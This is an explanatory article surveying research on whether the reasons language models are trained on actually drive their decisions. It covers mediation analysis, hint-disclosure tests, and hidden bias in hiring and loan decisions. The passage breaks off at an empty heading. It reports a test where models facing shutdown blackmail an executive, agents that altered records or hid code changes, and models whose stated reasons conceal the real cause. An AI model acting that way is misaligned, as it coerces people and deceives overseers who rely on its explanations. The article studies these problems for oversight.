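# Do the reasons a language model is trained on cause its behavior, or only justify it afterwards?

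## What it means to train a model on reasons

Training a language model on reasons means giving it examples of good answers along with text that explains why they are good. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and their developers increasingly use such explanations to shape a model's conduct as well as its skill. When Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published its description of how Claude should behave, it said that models "need to understand why we want them to behave in certain ways", because rules alone can misfire in situations nobody anticipated.

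A rationale is a text that gives reasons for an answer or action, whether it appears in the training data or in a model's own output. Models trained on rationales learn to write them, which is easy to see in their replies. It is much harder to establish whether the reasons a model writes help to produce its choices or are post hoc justification, meaning reasons that played no part in producing the choice they accompany.

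### How a language model learns

A language model takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). To write a reply, it selects one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the computation on the longer text. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the developer runs the model over a vast body of text, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. Developers don't program in the methods for predicting well. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), models learn their own strategies in training, and developers do not understand how the models do most of what they do.

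Pretraining produces a model that continues documents but does not yet answer questions well. Supervised fine-tuning applies the same procedure to a smaller, more carefully chosen set of example conversations, with replies the developer would like to see. The model learns to imitate these replies token by token, whether the tokens belong to a refusal or to the explanation for it.

Reinforcement learning doesn't use example replies. The model writes replies, a scorer rates them, and the algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Sometimes the scorer is a second model trained on people's judgments of replies; for mathematics or code, it can be a simple program that checks the answer. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, describe each token as an action and the prompt plus everything written so far as the state in which the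 model acts. In outcome-based reinforcement learning, the score depends only on the final answer and not on the reasoning before it. Every token gets a reward of zero except the last, which gets the score for the entire reply. That one score covers perhaps thousands of tokens and doesn't show which of them contributed to it.

That reasoning is the chain of thought, the text a model writes before its final answer. Users of earlier models could get it by adding "Let's think step by step" to a question, and many current models write pages of it without being asked. It can help because each new token depends on the text before it. Once a model has written an intermediate result, it can use that result to compute later tokens, though it may not.

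### How reasons get into the training

The most direct way to train a model on reasons is to write them into the example replies. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic did this. The researchers had Claude generate tens of thousands of fictional scenarios in which an AI agent has a strong goal and an unethical way of reaching it, and they kept replies in which the agent declines the unethical option. In some of these replies the agent barely considers that option, while in others it explains why it declines. For example, one agent could have changed the performance data in a comparison between itself and other systems. It objects that this would falsify records, complains that the comparison is unfair, and proposes to raise the complaint through proper channels. To get more replies that gave reasons, the researchers added an instruction about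 openness and respect for rules to the prompt, then deleted it before training. The model therefore trained on the reasons without the instruction that had produced them, and its conduct improved more than it did with the plainer replies. The reasons appear in the part of the reply that users read, because the researchers had switched off the model's separate reasoning text.

Models can also be trained on reasons in documents that are not replies. These documents are usually about a model spec, in which a developer describes how its model should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a spec written mainly for people to read and debate. Anthropic calls its own spec a constitution and wrote it primarily for Claude. The two companies' approaches have since become slightly more similar. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October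 2026) reorganizes the guidance around five values, on the grounds that models need to understand human intentions to judge well in situations their instructions don't cover.

Developers turn a spec into training material by having a model write many documents about it. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) add a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning in which the model trains on synthetic documents about what the spec requires and why, before it trains on example conversations. Kutasov and colleagues also used fiction in which the narration explains how an AI character reaches a decision. They suspect that a model learns a spec better from documents than from conversations because it acquires most of its knowledge from documents.

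Reasons can also come from a second model. In distillation, a teacher model answers many questions, often writing out its reasoning, and a student model trains on the transcripts, which contain the teacher's words but not the computation that produced them. DeepSeek used its reasoning model R1 to train several small models this way, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that they outperformed the ordinary versions of those models. OpenAI's deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about safety rules before it replies, also starts with supervised fine-tuning on reasoning written by a model.

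DeepSeek gave R1's predecessor, R1-Zero, no examples of reasoning to copy. It gave the model a template that called for reasoning and then an answer, and rewarded it for correct answers and for keeping to the format, but did not directly reward the content of the reasoning. The model wrote sixteen attempts at each question, and the algorithm took each attempt's reward, subtracted the group's average and divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four of the sixteen are right and all keep to the format. Each of the four then gets a weight of about +1.7 and each of the others about −0.6. The weight applies to every step in the attempt, whether or not that step helped the model reach its answer.

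During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Its reasoning grew longer, and it began to write "wait" and revisit earlier steps. It also sometimes switched between English and Chinese in a single passage. When training R1, DeepSeek added a reward for sticking to one language, which made the reasoning easier to read but the results slightly worse.

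### An assistant that declines to blackmail

Anthropic's work on explanations grew out of a test in which an AI agent with access to a company's email learns that the company is about to shut it down and that Kyle, the employee with authority over the shutdown, is having an affair. In fictional scenarios of this kind, models from across the industry sometimes resorted to blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues print some of the reasoning. In one transcript, the model calls blackmail "an ethical gray area" and goes ahead because a decommissioned system could no longer serve its goal. In another, a model trained on conversations that give users careful ethical advice considers five options, rejects blackmail as manipulation for the sake of self-preservation, grants that the new leadership has a right to its own priorities, and accepts the shutdown.

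Suppose a developer trains an assistant on examples in which an assistant refuses to blackmail someone and explains why. When tested, the trained assistant also refuses and explains why. Does it refuse because of the reasons it gives?

The training procedure leaves this open. Supervised fine-tuning treats the reason and the decision as one string of tokens, and when the reason comes first, the quantity it maximizes splits in two:

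log p(reason, decision | prompt) = log p(reason | prompt) + log p(decision | prompt, reason)

If every training example ends in a refusal, a model can score well on the last term by making refusal probable in any scene with a shutdown and a secret, regardless of what the reason contains. It can score equally well on those examples by making the refusal depend on the reason.

Something other than the stated reason could plausibly affect the model's behavior. In a related scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Kutasov and colleagues changed the name of the AI in the story. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI was not called Claude, although nobody would give a name as a reason for or against sabotage.

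### Plausible and faithful explanations

Researchers in explainable AI distinguish plausible explanations from faithful ones. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) defines an explanation as plausible if it convinces people or resembles the way they would reason, and faithful if it accurately reflects the process that produced the output. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) had earlier contrasted the two for language models that explain themselves. A reader can judge plausibility from the text, but the text alone cannot establish faithfulness, which is a claim about causes. The blackmailing transcript may well be faithful despite its bad ethics, and the high-minded refusal may not be. Human readers are also poor judges of explanations. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite experiments in which people often found models' explanations persuasive even when the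 answers were wrong.

Every step in a model's explanation can be correct even if the model didn't use those steps to reach its answer. In a study on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, and it answered 95. They then traced which of its features, internal patterns of activity that represent recognizable concepts, had contributed to the answer. They found two parallel paths. One estimated that the sum was near 92, and the other worked out that it ended in 5, since 6 plus 9 ends in 5. Combining these results gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had reached the answer, it wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1, and added the tens.

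That is the method schools teach, and the arithmetic is right, but the researchers found the model using a different method. Their tracing captures only a fraction of a model's computation, as Anthropic concedes, but they also have causal evidence for the last-digit path. The same feature is active when the model completes certain journal citations, where the publication year follows from the volume number and the journal's founding date. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

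The researchers attribute the mismatch to training. The model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but it learned to do sums through whatever weight adjustments produced correct answers. Nothing forced its explanations to match its method. In one respect, this case is easier to interpret than the blackmail one, because the model had already written 95 when it was asked about its method, so the explanation could not have influenced the answer. An assistant that writes its reasons before it refuses, however, might be using them.

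### Why it matters

Suppose an auditor reads the assistant's explanation that it declined a request because coercion is wrong. This gives the auditor some reason to expect the assistant to decline to coerce people in general, but only if the explanation is faithful. A merely plausible explanation shows only that the model can write well about coercion. Herrewijnen and colleagues write of explanations in general that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon."

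The answer also helps predict how the model will act in situations unlike those in its training data. OpenAI says its models can depart from their spec by producing the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then going wrong in a new situation. For example, two assistants could both pass the blackmail test with the same words about integrity, one refusing because the act would coerce somebody and the other because the scene contains an affair and a shutdown. If the affair were replaced with a tax debt and the shutdown with a lost contract, the threat would be just as coercive, but the cue that produced the second assistant's refusal would be gone. Good results on a familiar test therefore don't show which kind of assistant was tested. Anthropic has reported substantial progress on its original blackmail evaluations, but a follow-up study on its Alignment Science Blog in the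 summer of 2026 found agents in other simulated settings that altered records, hid a code change or mislabeled a transcript.

However, a model may behave well in new situations without explaining itself reliably, or the reverse. Li and colleagues gave two models different documents about the values behind a set of cheese preferences, then trained both on identical statements of those preferences. Afterwards, one model favored affordable art and transportation, and the other endorsed pro-American political positions. The reasons in the documents had changed what the models learned from the same examples. A change like this is in the weights, so it could affect what the blackmail assistant does even if the reasons it writes when deciding have no effect.

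## Two routes from a training rationale to behavior

A rationale in the training data can affect what a model later does along two routes:

training rationales → weights → action

training rationales → weights → written reason → action

Training on the rationales changes the weights. When a new prompt arrives, the weights and the prompt together produce the reasons the model writes, and they also affect its action directly. The last arrow on the second line of the diagram is uncertain. If that arrow exists, the words the model has just written affect what it does next.

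Training-time shaping is the effect of the first route, in which the rationales alter the weights and the altered weights change behavior even when the model writes no reasons. Inference-time mediation is the effect of the written reason on the action that follows it. If changing the written reason would not change the action, the reason is a post hoc justification, and the weights produce both the reason and the action.

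A model's written reasoning can always affect its answer, because each token can depend on the text before it. Whether it does in practice varies with the task, even within one model. In *Correlation or Causation*, Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025) replaced the reasoning steps of OpenAI's GPT-4 with random ones. Its accuracy at multiplication fell from 82 to 4 percent, but its accuracy at addition stayed above 99 percent. Accuracy at addition fell to 83 percent when the researchers left the steps alone and added a remark to the prompt that favored a wrong answer. They call this pattern a common cause, and they interpret the written steps in such cases as an explanation of an answer the model was already likely to give.

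Some sentences in a model's reasoning can also affect its behavior more than others. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied reasoning that ended in blackmail and regenerated it without the statements about self-preservation. The decisions hardly changed. Sentences that laid out a plan had more influence.

### Shaping and mediation, together and apart

*The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) gives an example of shaping without mediation. It compares transformers (the type of network behind language models) that learned tasks such as sorting from answers alone with others that learned from answers and worked steps. The models trained on worked steps reached accurate answers sooner. For a while early in training, though, some of their correct answers came with incorrect steps. The steps in the training data had already improved the weights, but the steps the models wrote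 were not yet reliable enough to account for the answers.

With longer training, the steps and answers came to agree. That doesn't prove that the answers depended on the steps, and the paper warns against treating such steps as an explanation of the model's thinking. The evidence for both effects is stronger on a task in which each operation needs the previous result. There, training on steps taught the model to write them, and writing them helped it reach the answer by extending what the transformer could compute.

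Mediation can also occur without any shaping by rationales. In *Of Chains and Gains*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used outcome-based reinforcement learning to train models to rate image quality. They then showed a trained model with 32 billion weights an image, along with the reasoning it had written about a different image. Its ratings correlated more strongly with people's opinions of the other image (0.67) than with their opinions of the image it was shown (0.39). The reasoning influenced the ratings even though this stage of training had included no rationales to imitate. Pretraining surely had included some, so it only makes sense to ask whether a particular set of rationales shaped the model.

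Neither effect is present in the earlier assistant whose refusal is only a response to the affair and the shutdown. It learned to write about integrity from the rationales in its training, but it would have refused just as often without them, and it would still refuse if someone deleted what it wrote. Rationales can fail to shape conduct. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on conversations that gave ethical advice, but skipped the step in which Claude rewrote the replies to fit its constitution. The model still misbehaved in 19 percent of tests, compared with 22 percent before training. With the rewriting, the rate was about 1 percent.

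Training on reasons can therefore shape a model's behavior even if the reasons the model writes before acting don't affect what it does. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) reports that for 70 to 97 percent of prompts, reasoning models made the same decision about whether to refuse or comply with or without written thinking, and concludes that the thinking is largely post hoc. Some of those prompts may have been too clear-cut for any thinking to change the decision. But even if the thinking never affected the decision, the training rationales could still have taught the models to refuse.

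Better behavior after training on reasons doesn't show that the model uses those reasons when it acts. In Kutasov and colleagues' main comparison, training on refusals alone cut misbehavior from 22 to 15 percent, and training on refusals that discussed ethics cut it to about 3 percent. The trained models could write out their reasons during the tests, so the extra 12-point drop could have come from that reasoning or from training changing their behavior directly.

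### Dividing up an improvement

Researchers need a third measurement to separate the two routes. In an invented example, a model trained on actions alone, which writes no reasons, declines to do something harmful in 60 percent of new cases. A second model, trained on the same actions with reasons, declines in 90 percent. For the third measurement, the researchers keep the second model from writing reasons, and it declines in 85 percent.

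Training on reasons has added 30 points. Of these, 25 remain when the model writes nothing, so they come from shaping. The other 5 disappear with the text, so they come from mediation. (The 5 is a net figure: writing reasons might turn 8 percent of cases into refusals and 3 percent into compliance.)

Now suppose that the second model declines in only 62 percent of cases when it can't write reasons. Shaping then accounts for 2 points and mediation for 28. With reasons switched on, the model still declines in 90 percent of cases. But a developer who turned off the reasoning to save money would lose almost all of the benefit, whereas the loss in the first version would have been small.

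Telling a model not to write out its reasoning doesn't reliably stop it. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) told 29 open-weight models to show no working, but the models still answered at length a third of the time. Sixteen of 20 published comparisons had done nothing to prevent this. The researchers therefore also forced direct answers by starting the answer for the model and cutting it off after a few words. For the most accurate model they tested, the benefit of reasoning was 2.7 points compared with the answers it gave when only told to show no working, and 16.0 points compared with the forced answers.

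An error of that kind would greatly inflate the estimated effect of shaping in the invented example. The model there declines in 62 percent of cases when it writes no reasons. If it wrote reasons in a third of the supposedly silent runs and declined in 90 percent of those, the researchers would measure a rate of about 71 percent and credit shaping with 11 points instead of 2.

### Direct and indirect effects

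Causal mediation analysis is the general method for dividing an effect between a route through an intermediate variable, the mediator, and a route that bypasses it. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, illustrates it with discrimination in hiring. An applicant's sex might influence a hiring decision directly, or indirectly through qualifications. To isolate the direct effect, we ask whether the employer would have decided differently if the applicant's sex had been different but their qualifications the same.

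Here the cause is the kind of training and the mediator is the written reason. Let Y(training, text) be the rate at which a model declines, given its training and the text in front of it when it decides. Pearl's definitions then become:

direct effect = Y(with reasons, no text) − Y(actions alone, no text)

indirect effect = Y(actions alone, reasons text) − Y(actions alone, no text)

The direct effect is the 25 points from the first version of the example. The indirect effect has to be measured separately and is not the remaining 5 points. To measure it, researchers would paste the reasons the second model wrote into the first model's context and see how often the first model declines. The example left out this test, so the table adds invented results for it.

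| Training | Text before the decision | Declines, first version | Declines, second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions alone | None | 60% | 60% |
| Actions alone | Reasons pasted from the other model | 80% | 60% |
| Actions with reasons | None | 85% | 62% |
| Actions with reasons | Its own reasons | 90% | 90% |

In the first version, pasted reasons raise the action-only model from 60 to 80 percent, an indirect effect of 20 points. The direct effect is 25 points, so the two effects add up to 45, but the whole improvement is only 30. The routes overlap because the new weights and the text would each have fixed many of the same cases. The credit each route gets therefore depends on which change comes first. Shaping gets 25 points and mediation 5 if the weights change first, while shaping gets 10 and mediation 20 if the text comes first. *Extracting Mechanisms from Heterogeneous Effects* (2024)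 calls the 25 the pure direct effect and the 10 the total direct effect. These two direct effects are guaranteed to be equal only when the cause and the mediator don't interact, and the data can't determine which one is right.

The second version has the opposite kind of interaction. Pasted reasons have no effect on the action-only model, and the new weights have almost no effect without text, but together they add 30 points. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated with a certain drug, and for whom the drug works only with aspirin. If aspirin is held at zero, its untreated level, the drug has no direct effect on this patient. The drug still helps, because being treated with it also leads the patient to take aspirin.

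Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, deal with the problem by counting the interaction separately. They take the result with both changes, subtract the results with each change alone, and add back the result with neither. In the first version this gives 90 − 85 − 80 + 60 = −15, which is the overlap. In the second it gives 90 − 62 − 60 + 60 = 28. The 28 points credited to mediation earlier come from the two changes together, because the model needs both the text and the training that makes it respond to the text.

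Li, Zhu and colleagues ran this kind of exchange with their image raters. Training raised the agreement between a 7-billion-weight model's ratings and people's from 0.60 to 0.89, where 1 is a perfect match in ranking. They then had the trained model rate images using the untrained model's reasoning, and the untrained model rate them using the trained model's reasoning. Both scored 0.88. Either the new weights or the new reasoning could produce nearly the whole gain, so crediting 95 percent of it to one of them would be correct but very misleading. In the 32-billion-weight model, more of the gain came through the reasoning. Training raised agreement from 0.58 to 0.82, while the new weights with the old reasoning reached 0.66 and the old weights with the new reasoning reached 0.79.

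Reasoning text can mediate a model's answer without giving the true reason for it. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, added hints to multiple-choice questions and collected reasoning that never mentioned them. When they pasted this reasoning into prompts without the hint, it still made the hinted answer more probable, so the text was carrying the hint's influence.

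### Necessary and sufficient reasons

A reason is necessary for a choice if the model would have chosen differently without it. It is sufficient if supplying it produces the choice. Deleting a written reason tests whether it is necessary and inserting one tests whether it is sufficient, and a reason can pass one test and fail the other.

Li, Zhu and colleagues gave an untrained 7-billion-weight model reasoning about a different image from the one it was rating. The model's ratings followed that reasoning, and their agreement with people's opinions of the actual image fell from 0.60 to 0.05. When the researchers instead replaced the reasoning with meaningless filler of the same length, agreement did not fall. Reasoning could therefore change the rating, but the model did not need it to rate well, presumably because it could still use the image. The filler test alone would have wrongly suggested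 that the reasoning had no effect.

In the second version of the invented example, the written reasons are necessary but not sufficient for most of the improvement. Most of it disappears without them, but they have no effect on a model with different training.

Whether reasoning is enough to change a model's action also depends on how strongly the model favors another action. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes an experiment that inserted an agent's second-choice action into its reasoning. The insertion always changed the preferred action when the agent had given its eventual action a probability below 0.7, and changed it 62.5 percent of the time when that probability was 0.95 or more. Inserting a neutral sentence changed the preferred action in 9.6 percent of cases.

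A choice can also have two reasons that are each sufficient, so that neither is necessary. An assistant might decline to blackmail Kyle because the threat would coerce him and also because company policy forbids it. If a researcher deleted one reason at a time, the assistant would still decline, and the researcher could wrongly conclude that neither reason affected the choice.

### Reasons a model uses without reading them back

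Suppose that, as the assistant processes the emails about Kyle, its internal computation represents the threat as coercive, and that this representation makes it decline. It then writes that the threat would be coercive, and declines. A researcher deletes the sentence, and the assistant declines anyway. The written reason has no arrow to the action, so by the diagram it is a post hoc justification. Yet the assistant did decline because the threat was coercive. The diagram needs another element:

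weights → internal use of the reason → action

weights → internal use of the reason → written reason

In this case, the sentence accurately reports a cause of the behavior without being a cause itself. Strictly speaking, a justification is post hoc only if the text did not cause the behavior and the reason it gives played no part inside the model. Claude 3.5 Haiku's claim that it adds by carrying the 1 meets this test as far as anyone can tell, because researchers who traced its addition found that it used a different method.

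Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, could often predict from a model's internal activity whether it would call an external tool, sometimes before it had written any reasoning. When they pushed that activity toward the opposite decision, the model's behavior flipped in 7 to 79 percent of cases, depending on the model and benchmark, and its written reasoning often rationalized the flip. This is strong evidence that the written reasoning did not produce those decisions, but it doesn't show whether they were based on a good reason or an irrelevant cue.

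Editing a reason can also fail to change behavior because the reason has already shaped other parts of the text. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) describes a test in which an agent had to choose whether to move a file. Editing the file's status in the agent's finished reasoning shifted the model's internal estimate of that status, but changed the choice in only one pair of cases. The plan the agent had written earlier was still in the text, and the agent may have followed it.

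To test whether a model uses a piece of reasoning internally, researchers have to change the model itself. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues did this in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (2025). They took one sentence at a time from a model's reasoning and adjusted the weights to make its content less probable, then asked the original question again and had the model answer without any reasoning. If the answer changed, they concluded that the model had been using that content internally. In Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, erasing a sentence this way changed the answers to 44 percent of a set of elementary science questions, while inserting a mistake into the written reasoning changed only 18 percent. Erasure had the larger effect in most of their comparisons, but not all. In Microsoft's Phi-3, on questions that need several facts, erasure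 changed 22 percent of answers and inserted mistakes changed 50 percent.

Erasing knowledge from a model might change an answer by damaging something else. Tutek and colleagues checked for this and found that the altered models still gave the same answers to about 95 percent or more of other questions from the same sets. They treat their figures for how often the explanations were faithful as a lower bound. Where an answer stayed the same, the erasure may have failed, the model may have had a second line of reasoning that led to the same answer, or the explanation may have been post hoc.

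## Stated reasons that leave out the real cause

If researchers already know one thing that affected a model's answer, they can check whether the model's stated reasons mention it. In the hint test, they add a hint to a question, see whether the answer changes, and then look for the hint in the model's reasoning.

### How the hint test works

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose weights anyone can download. Each model first answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint. It then answered every question again under six different hints, all of which favored the same wrong answer. One hint, for example, said that a Stanford professor believed that answer was correct. Young kept only the cases in which the model had switched to the hinted answer, and had another language model judge whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. This gives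 a disclosure rate:

disclosure rate = switches in which the reasoning acknowledges the hint ÷ all switches to the hinted answer

If a model switches its answer after seeing a hint on 100 questions and acknowledges the hint in 30 of them, its acknowledgment rate is 30 percent. Questions on which it ignored the hint don't count, because there was no influence to disclose.

The method goes back to Turpin and colleagues (2023), who put misleading features into the prompts for hard reasoning tasks. In some prompts, the position of the answers in the worked examples followed a pattern, and in others an authority figure endorsed an answer. By Young's account, these features systematically shifted the models' answers, but the models' explanations never mentioned them. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) then applied the test to reasoning models, using the six kinds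 of hint that Young later adopted. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 percent. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

### Results on 2026 models

The models in Young's study disclosed hints more often, but their rates ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained almost none of this variation. The kind of hint made a large difference, as Young's figures for the five hints that added text to the question show.

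| What the hint told the model | Disclosure rate |
|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believed this answer | 53.9% |
| Tags attached to the question listed this answer as the key | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expected this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone had obtained this answer by unauthorized access | 79.4% |

The absolute rates are unreliable, so comparisons within one study are safer than comparisons between studies. Young measured 74.8 percent for DeepSeek-R1, nearly twice Anthropic's figure, and suggests that more explicit hints, updates to the model and a looser standard of acknowledgment account for the gap. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, couldn't reproduce Anthropic's figure for R1 either. When its researchers had two models judge the same transcripts, Claude 3 Opus came close to the original number, while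 the much newer Claude Opus 4.8 found far more disclosure.

Redwood Research reran Anthropic's test on 30 models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 and several versions of Gemini. Anthropic had written in its reports on newer Claude models that they no longer followed hints often enough for the test to work. In the rerun, every model still followed some of them. The GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints at some of the highest rates and rarely mentioned them. (OpenAI releases only a summary of these models' reasoning, so the summary may have dropped some mentions.)

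All 30 models disclosed a hint less often when it was right than when it was wrong, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. Some of that gap came from questions the model could have solved anyway on another try, but the median was still 19 points after the researchers removed them. A plausible explanation is that a right answer usually has a good argument behind it, which the model can write out without mentioning the hint. If so, it is also hard to tell from the assistant's stated reasons why it declines to blackmail Kyle, because refusing is a right answer with good arguments that the assistant could give whatever actually caused the refusal.

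An agent often picks up cues from emails and files it has opened rather than from the user's request. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) compared these two sources in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*. They asked 15 open-weight models for help with questions such as a county board's vote on resettling refugees, and put the same evidence of the user's leanings either in the user's message or in a tool's output. Among the answers that matched those leanings, they counted how often the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer. Every model recorded this less often when the evidence came from a tool, with differences ranging from 8 points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Every model also recorded it less often when it had to infer the leaning from raw emails or browsing history than when a summary stated it.

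Telling the models to name the source of everything they used did not reliably help. In seven models it narrowed the gap in disclosure between cues from tools and cues in user messages, but in four of those it did this mainly by making disclosure worse for messages. Gema and colleagues also had GPT-5.6-Luna read the transcripts and score how likely the model was to have tailored its answer. It ranked a tailored answer above an untailored one 71 to 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Showing it the reasoning as well as the answer added one or two points when the cue was in the user's message, and made no detectable improvement when the cue came from a tool.

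A model may also disclose a cause in its thinking but leave it out of the answer that users see. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports on 10,506 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. In 55.4 percent of them, only the thinking mentioned the hint, and in 0.5 percent, only the visible answer did. The mentions were counted by keyword, and a model can mention a hint without relying on it, but someone who reads only the answer will miss many of these mentions.

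### Omissions in ordinary decisions

The same method works with details that appear in real applications instead of planted hints. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had a language model suggest details that might affect decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions. They made pairs of applications that differed in one of these details and gave both versions to seven models. They reported a detail as an unmentioned bias if its effect on decisions was statistically significant and the reasoning cited it in no more than 30 percent of the pairs where the decision flipped.

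In one pair of loan applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion, Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one and approved the other. It described the ratio of debt to income as an insurmountable problem in the rejection, and as a concern that good credit outweighed in the approval. Either explanation would look sensible on its own, so a reader would have to compare them to notice the problem. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in 12.4 percent of the responses where the decision flipped.

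In hiring, five of the seven models favored female candidates without citing gender. The effects were mostly 3 to 5 points, and Arcuschin and colleagues caution that an edit meant to change one detail can change others too. They also counted a detail as mentioned when a model only called it irrelevant, so a model could pass this check while denying a real influence. Grok 4.1 Fast brought up demographic details far more often than the other models, sometimes only to call them irrelevant to the loan.

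### When using the cue takes work

These cues are easy to use because a model can read "the answer is B" and choose B without writing anything about it. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, tested whether models still leave out the cue when it is harder to use. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* describes math problems that the models failed in ten out of ten attempts, paired with clues to the answer. Some clues stated the answer outright, while others hid it in a calculation or a brainteaser in an email. If a model solved the problem when given a clue, it had almost certainly used the clue.

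Among 21,272 runs in which the model needed written reasoning to decipher the clue, METR found only three in which it plausibly neither showed the steps nor mentioned the clue. But models did not reliably admit to using a clue, even a hard one. METR gives an invented example in which the model shows the calculation that produced its answer but gives a false source for it. The clue reads "answer is 7 + 8 * 2", and the model writes that it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23.

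METR used a prompt that got the models to follow the clues consistently, which may also have made them more likely to mention the clues. Still, the result fits the earlier finding that written steps matter most when a task needs them. A model is most likely to leave a cue out of its stated reasons when it can act on the cue directly, as may well happen when it favors one applicant or refuses by reflex.

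### Reasoning that carries a cause without naming it

Macar and colleagues tested whether reasoning that leaves out a hint still affects the answer by moving reasoning from one prompt to another. They used a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and asked it each multiple-choice question 100 times with a hint that a professor favored a particular wrong answer and 100 times without the hint. They found 40 questions on which the hint raised the rate of that answer by more than 10 percentage points. For each of these questions, they picked by hand one piece of reasoning that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

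They then removed the hint from the prompt, pasted in the first sentence of that reasoning, and had the model finish the reasoning and answer 100 times. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on to the end. The more of the reasoning the model received, the more often it chose the hinted answer. The increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible for most of it.

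Some increase was inevitable because the researchers had chosen reasoning that ended in the hinted answer, but the gradual rise is more informative. If the reasoning had been filler until the last line, a model that never saw the hint should have kept returning to its usual answer until that line. Instead, the bias built up through many small choices about which facts to recall and whether to reconsider. The model wrote "Wait", which often marks a change of mind, 30 percent less frequently when the hint was present.

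Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning" and regard it as real reasoning with a bias. The rival view is that the hint settles the answer at the start and the model then writes a case for it. The transplant can't fully rule this out, since a persuasive case for a wrong answer might also sway a model that never saw the hint. The transplant shows that the text is enough to pass on much of the hint's effect, but not that the text was necessary in the original run, where the hint was still in the prompt and could affect the answer directly.

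Zaman and Srivastava measured how much of a hint's effect went through the model's reasoning and how much bypassed it. Most of the effect generally bypassed the reasoning when tags in the prompt stated the answer, but more of it generally went through the reasoning when black squares marked the right options in worked examples and the hinted option in the question. Their automated judge missed many mentions of hints, so some of the reasoning they classed as not mentioning the hint may have mentioned it. Macar and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing their examples by hand.

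An explanation can also omit a cause because it is incomplete. Zaman and Srivastava sampled many explanations for each question and calculated how often at least one of 16 explanations would mention the hint. For the professor hint, the figure was close to 90 percent for one small model, Gemma 3 4B, but below 50 percent for two others. Extra samples barely raised the figure for the tags and black squares. The researchers argue that the mentions are not just lucky draws among 16 explanations, because luck should have raised the figures for every kind of hint.

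### The resume experiment

Macar and colleagues found a similar pattern in hiring. They had Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, decide whether to interview candidates for a mid-level IT job. Each resume appeared under four names, stereotypically male or female and Black or White, with everything else unchanged. They chose eight cases in which the model's decision varied from run to run, and collected 500 pieces of reasoning for each pairing of resume and name. They then grouped similar sentences and measured each group's effect by restarting the model before and after a sentence from the group and comparing how often it chose to interview the candidate.

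Sentences that called the candidate overqualified, for example, strongly favored a no. The largest difference in decisions was between Black women and White men. The model tended to write favorable sentences more often for the candidates it favored in its decisions, though the correlation was modest (0.25). It almost never cited ethnicity or gender, but they influenced which job-related remarks it made, and those remarks influenced the decision.

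A separate statistical analysis attributed an average of 77.5 percent of the name's effect to differences in which sentences appeared. This is weaker evidence than the restarts, because a sentence can accompany a decision without causing it. In the researchers' own example, "Therefore, the answer is no" almost always precedes a no but has hardly any effect of its own, because the earlier reasoning has already determined the answer.

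Written reasons can affect a decision even when they leave out a cause. Calling a candidate "overqualified" may have lowered their chances, and deleting the word might have changed the decision. But the word is a poor guide to what the model will do with the next candidate, because it doesn't explain why the model used it for this one. To find out, an auditor would have to compare the reasoning across candidates who differ only in name.

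### Credit for a rationale and credit for an explanation

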